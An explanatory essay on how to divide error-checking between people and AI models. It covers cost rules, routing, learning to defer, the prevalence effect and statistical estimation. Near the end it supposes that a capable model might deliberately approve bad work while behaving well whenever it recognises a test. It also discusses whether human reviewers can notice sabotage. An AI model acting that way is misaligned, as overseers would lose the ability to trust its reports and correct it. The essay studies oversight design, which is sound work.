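Humans' lead over models in catching errors has shrunk or disappeared wherever the material is text and there is a clear standard of correctness. Model judges now match human graders on competition proofs, and GPT-6 Astra matches people at reading text in pictures. Of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, Claude Opus 5 missed half as many as Claude Opus 4.6 had five months earlier. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try.

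Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI at work, argues in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the remaining weaknesses are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". This is slightly overstated for factual claims, since the latest models still hallucinate. But it fits the results of Hong and colleagues, whose models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement or inferring a pattern from examples.

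People are still much better than models at inferring what a scene implies, counting objects in videos and searching a complicated picture. Models also still tend to make the same errors as each other. This was true of the leaderboard models of 2024 and of the frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested in 2026, but the studies used different measures, so it is unclear whether the tendency has grown.

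No study has compared people with the strongest current models at catching physical danger, social manipulation or stale facts. The human advantages in those rows come from tests of GPT-5-mini, Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and ordinary review tools, and some of those advantages may already have disappeared with newer models.

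## Dividing the checking between people and models

Who should check for a certain kind of error depends on more than who catches more of them. Human review takes time and money, some mistakes do far more harm than others, and a person can overturn a correct verdict as well as a wrong one. A simple rule accounts for all of this.

### The cost rule

Suppose that, for some class of items, a model's verdict is wrong with probability p and a human verdict with probability q. A wrong verdict costs L, whoever gives it, and a human review costs c. Relying on the model costs pL per item on average, and replacing its verdict with a human one costs qL + c. The human verdict is the better choice when

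(p − q)L > c

The difference p − q equals the opportunity minus the risk within the class, because the items that both sides get wrong cancel out.

On the 280 sentences where the AI fact-checker built by Jain and colleagues had low confidence, the AI was wrong 39.5% of the time and the human panels 28.7%. If a wrong verdict costs $50, using the panel's verdict instead of the AI's saves an average of 0.108 × $50 = $5.40 per sentence, so human review is worthwhile if it costs less than that. Shi and colleagues paid their raters about $15 an hour. At that wage, if a rater gives 25 verdicts an hour, the average of 5.5 verdicts behind each panel answer would cost about $3.30.

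A single rater may be better value. In a later wave, raters working alone were wrong on a little under a third of these sentences, so one verdict, at 60 cents, gives more than half of the panel's benefit for less than a fifth of the cost. If each mistake costs $50, the other 4.5 verdicts cost more than the extra benefit they bring.

With L still at $50, other classes of item give very different results:

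| Class of items | Model wrong (p) | People wrong (q) | Value of a human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual sentences, low AI confidence | 39.5% | 28.7% | $5.40 |
| Factual sentences, high AI confidence | 7.6% | 17.8% | −$5.10 |
| Household-robot tasks (Sonnet) | 21.7% | 15.3% | $3.20 |
| When to treat groups differently (Sonnet) | 15.5% | 62.1% | −$23.30 |

A negative value means that q exceeds p, so replacing the model's verdict does harm even if the review is free. Raising L increases that harm, so high stakes alone are not enough reason to let a person decide.

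Using the same L for every mistake is a simplification. On the trading agents' reports, the human verdicts include 29 fewer false accusations than Sonnet's but four more missed deceptive reports, so they are better only if a miss is less than about seven times as bad as a false accusation.

When the stakes are high, it can still be worth having a person check the outputs as well as the model, rather than instead of it. Of the same 1,000 outputs, 100 are wrong, and the model alone misses 20 of those. If a person also reads every output and somebody acts on every flag the person or the model raises, only 8 errors get through, but there are 40 more false alarms. At $2 per review and $5 per false alarm, the second check costs $2,200 and prevents 12 misses, so it saves money if a missed error costs more than about $183.

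The rule also treats a review as all or nothing, although a checker can look for one minute or for twenty. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which any error takes five minutes to find on average. Repairing it takes ten minutes, and missing it loses 600 minutes later. Searching for longer is worthwhile as long as more than 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of drafts still contain an undiscovered error. If a model errs in 10% of its drafts, the checker should spend about 12 minutes on each, but if it errs in 1%, less than one minute. Either way, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. In this model, a more accurate AI saves checking time but doesn't improve the final work until its error rate falls below 0.85%, when checking is no longer worthwhile.

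Choosing how much to check requires knowing the error rate. Lijo told an AI reviewer that a drafting model erred one-tenth as often as it did. The reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it had the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The experiment used one AI model as the reviewer, so it is not direct evidence about people.

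### Choosing the items

Using a model's confidence to choose items for human review is easy, and it worked for fact-checking, but it gained little or nothing on most of the other tasks Shi and colleagues tested. A rule based on confidence can also leave almost every item to the model. The threshold they fitted for Gemini sent only 54 of 3,163 items to people and recovered 15 of the 418 errors that people could have corrected.

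Choosing by kind of task requires only an estimate of p and q for each kind, and it can do as well as more elaborate methods. Choosing the more accurate of Sonnet and the human panels for each of Shi and colleagues' eight datasets would have scored about 68.1%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone and 68.0% for the best confidence-based rule. Nearly all of the gain over Sonnet comes from giving people the household-robot tasks. The 68.1% and 68.0% figures both benefit from hindsight, because the choices of side and rule relied on the test results. Finer divisions are harder to apply consistently. The model that decided who should answer each question changed its decision on 20 of 54 logic puzzles when the researchers added examples to its instructions.

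Checking where two models disagree is another easy way to find possible errors, but it can't reveal the errors they share. Sonnet was wrong on 33% of the test items, and Gemini was right on less than a quarter of those. Models may be especially likely to miss omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran several frontier models and two commercial tools on them. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The other seven were all places where Litvak had deleted information. Litvak did not count false alarms, so the value of pooling the systems is uncertain.

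Disagreement between a person and a model is more informative because their errors overlap less, but finding it requires a person to judge every item first.

It makes sense to spend money on human review where the stakes are high, as long as people check those items more accurately than the model or catch errors it misses. But the stakes are not always obvious beforehand. For example, changes to the files that instruct coding agents often arrive inside larger changes to ordinary code.

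### Learning to defer

Confidence-based routing estimates how likely the model is to be wrong on each item but ignores how likely the person is to be wrong. Learning to defer estimates both. Researchers collect items with known answers and record a model verdict and a human verdict on each. They then train a router to predict from an item's content which side is more likely to be right. The router applies the cost rule item by item and defers to the person when

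[p(x) − q(x)]L > c

where p(x) and q(x) are its estimates for item x. Some versions train the model and the router together, so that the model specialises in the items it will keep.

Shi and colleagues tried a simple version with the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B. They trained a router on 794 questions to predict whether a person would do better than the model, based on the model's internal state after it had processed the question. The router sent 95.8% of the test questions to people and the rest to Qwen. Of the questions sent to Qwen, only Qwen was right on 36 and only people were right on 23, so the router got 13 more correct answers than always asking people. It did best on the reasoning puzzles, getting 105 of 238 right, compared with 96 for Qwen and 95 for people.

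Such a router depends on its record of how people perform. Learning-to-defer methods usually treat human accuracy as fixed, but Jain and colleagues' raters improved with practice, and assistance changes which errors people make. Replacing the model also makes the record outdated.

A rule that uses only the model's confidence to decide which verdicts people check will miss confident errors. Even if the model is perfectly calibrated, about one in 20 verdicts with 95% confidence is wrong, and its confidence score is the same as that of the 19 right ones. Confident errors can outnumber less confident ones because most verdicts are confident. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, routing worked, but 125 of the AI's 236 errors were above the confidence threshold and never reached a person.

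Finding confident errors requires some other signal, such as a known weakness of the model, or checking items that nothing has flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of error control in US food assistance, illustrates the benefit of checking unflagged cases. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, reviewing only the flagged cases met the target in 17 jurisdictions, and adding ordinary human review raised that number to 25. When the AI flagged all of those errors, adding human review still raised the number from 21 to 27, because the AI could not detect some kinds of error.

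### People miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites the classic experiment, in which people searched pictures for a target. When the share of pictures containing the target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also show the effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

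Adding more people doesn't always help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them, and the majority answer of seven students missed even more. If each person recognises a cancerous cell with probability r, three independent people reach the right majority with probability

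r³ + 3r²(1 − r)

This is lower than r whenever r is below one half. With r at 0.489, it is 0.484.

Rarity seems to change people's threshold for reporting an error rather than their ability to see one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one (Hedges' g = −1.80, a difference in standard deviations), but their sensitivity did not change significantly (g = 0.13). The shift in threshold was larger in smaller studies, so −1.80 may overstate it. Some reluctance to report is reasonable when errors are rare, because a doubtful item is more likely to be fine, but it does harm when a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

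Anyone applying the cost rule should therefore measure q on a realistic mix of items. A person who catches 93% of the errors in a test where half the outputs are wrong may catch far fewer in daily work, and the problem could grow as models make fewer mistakes. But these experiments all used visual tasks, so the size of the effect for code or prose is uncertain. The shift was also larger when people learned after each item whether they had been right, and reviewers of AI outputs seldom get that feedback.

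One remedy is to lead people to expect errors more often. Epping and colleagues tested this in a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, where 20% of the unlabelled pictures showed cancerous cells. Workers also labelled pictures with known answers and received feedback on them. They missed fewer cancerous cells when half of these known pictures were cancerous than when 20% were. Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and correcting for the workers' tendency to set them too low, helped further. A team that checks AI outputs could mix in known errors in the same way. But in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. Routing only some items to people may also help, because the model's verdicts are wrong much more often on those items.

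### People working with AI often do worse than the better of the two

The other limit applies when people see a model's output before they decide. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

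The result depended on which side was better to begin with. Where people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One of the studies found both patterns with the same design and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
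| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The finding is therefore a reason for caution about assistance, but it is little evidence about routing or about combining verdicts that people and models reach separately. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 2,100 cases in which combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than either alone, because people and AI made different errors.

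Later work has both challenged and supported the finding. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022–23. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants found out the right answers. When people saw AI explanations without this feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people got both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do better (g = 0.30), but the interval includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them may explain the result.

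Feedback may thus help people learn when to trust a model but also make them miss rare errors more often. Practicing on a set of items where half are wrong might avoid this conflict, but neither Berger and colleagues nor Epping and colleagues tested that with AI advice.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.35). Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this is only a correlation across studies.

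*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people improved by 16–24 percentage points when they worked with an AI. That gain is relative to people working alone, and Vaccaro and colleagues found such a gain too, so the two results need not conflict. More surprisingly, people also improved on problems the AI could not solve by itself. In a second dataset, where people only received advice, they gained nothing when the AI was wrong. Working through a problem with a model may therefore help in a way that only seeing its verdict does not.

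An experiment on finding errors in research code gives less reason for optimism. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to teams that checked published social science. Teams without AI found significantly more major coding errors than teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant. Teams that left most of the work to ChatGPT found fewer errors of every kind, though newer models would probably do better.

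### Using people to measure errors

People can also check a small random sample to find out how far a model judge's count of errors is off, without correcting its other verdicts. If a verdict counts as 1 when it flags an output and 0 when it approves one, the estimate is

estimated error rate = model's average verdict on all items + average human-minus-model difference on the sample

Suppose a model judge flags 8% of 100,000 outputs. People check a random sample of 1,000 from the full set and find errors in 10%, while the model flagged 7% of the same sample. The model's figure is three points too low on the sample, so the estimate for all the outputs is 8% + (10% − 7%) = 11%. Statisticians call this a difference estimator, and in machine learning it is the basis of prediction-powered inference.

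The estimate is higher than the 10% from people alone because the model flagged less of the sample than of the whole collection, which suggests that the sample contained fewer bad outputs than usual by chance. The method can also be more precise than the human sample alone. Suppose people and the model flag 60 of the same outputs in the sample, people alone flag another 40, and the model alone flags another 10. The margin of error is then about 1.4 points instead of 1.9, and people would have to check about 1,800 outputs to match it without the model. If people and the model flagged mostly different outputs, the correction would add noise, and the human average alone would be more precise.

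The model judge can be biased, but the human labels must be right on average, with any missed errors and false alarms cancelling out. If people catch only 70% of the errors and raise no false alarms, the true rate in the example is nearly 16%, not 11%. Human labels can be far off. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study of AI-written clinical notes in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. About three-quarters of the reviewer's flags were false alarms if the clinicians were right, but if the reviewer was right, correcting its figure to match theirs would hide about three-quarters of the faulty notes. The two may also have applied different standards.

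The people who label the sample should therefore work without seeing the model's verdicts, because seeing them could bias the labels toward the model's mistakes. Because the sample is small, a team can use experts, spend more time on each item or collect several independent opinions on it. These careful labels can also supply p and q for the cost rule. Ordinary review can't supply them by itself, because treating its verdicts as correct would set q to zero.

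A random sample includes confident errors in proportion to how common they are, but it is a poor way to find very rare ones. An error that occurs once in 10,000 outputs would be absent from a sample of 1,000 about nine times in ten. In Lijo's example, a team would need 352 checks in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, the level at which it can stop checking.

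### Whether to keep people where models are more accurate

The cost rule would end human review wherever people are wrong more often than the model. Jain and colleagues give several reasons to keep people involved. On questions about what people value, human preferences are the standard by definition. A model may predict them well in familiar cases, but in a completely new situation somebody has to ask people what they want. This argument doesn't apply to whether a program runs or a proof is valid. People can also express their values earlier, by writing the model judge's rules or labelling its training data.

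Jain and colleagues also argue that a capable model might deliberately approve bad work. If it behaved well whenever it recognised a test, its past accuracy would be weak evidence that it could be trusted. People can be dishonest too, but organisations have long experience of guarding against that. But human review helps only if reviewers can notice sabotage, and lay panels were less accurate than either Sonnet or Gemini at judging records of possibly harmful agents. For some work, an exact test such as a formal proof checker reduces the need to trust either people or models.

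Shared errors are another reason to have people do some of the checking. The cost rule counts mistakes one at a time, but if developers train a model on the verdicts of a judge with the same blind spot, they may reward the same mistake repeatedly and make it more common. A person who is wrong more often, but about different things, could notice the pattern.

The argument against letting a less accurate person overrule the model is that this adds errors, costs money and may give others a false sense of safety. Jain and colleagues accept much of this. They expect that, by default, AI alone will keep outperforming people who work with AI, and in that case they see little reason to keep people in most decisions. They regard research on combining people and AI as one of the few technical ways to change that course.

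Apart from questions of values, the reasons for keeping people involved support an independent check on the model more than a human veto over each verdict. People can audit a random sample or raise objections that lead to a closer look, which can expose sabotage or a repeated mistake without replacing better verdicts with worse ones. This works only if auditors have the skill to recognise a problem and the time to look for it, so a few expert audits may be worth more than quick human approval of every output.
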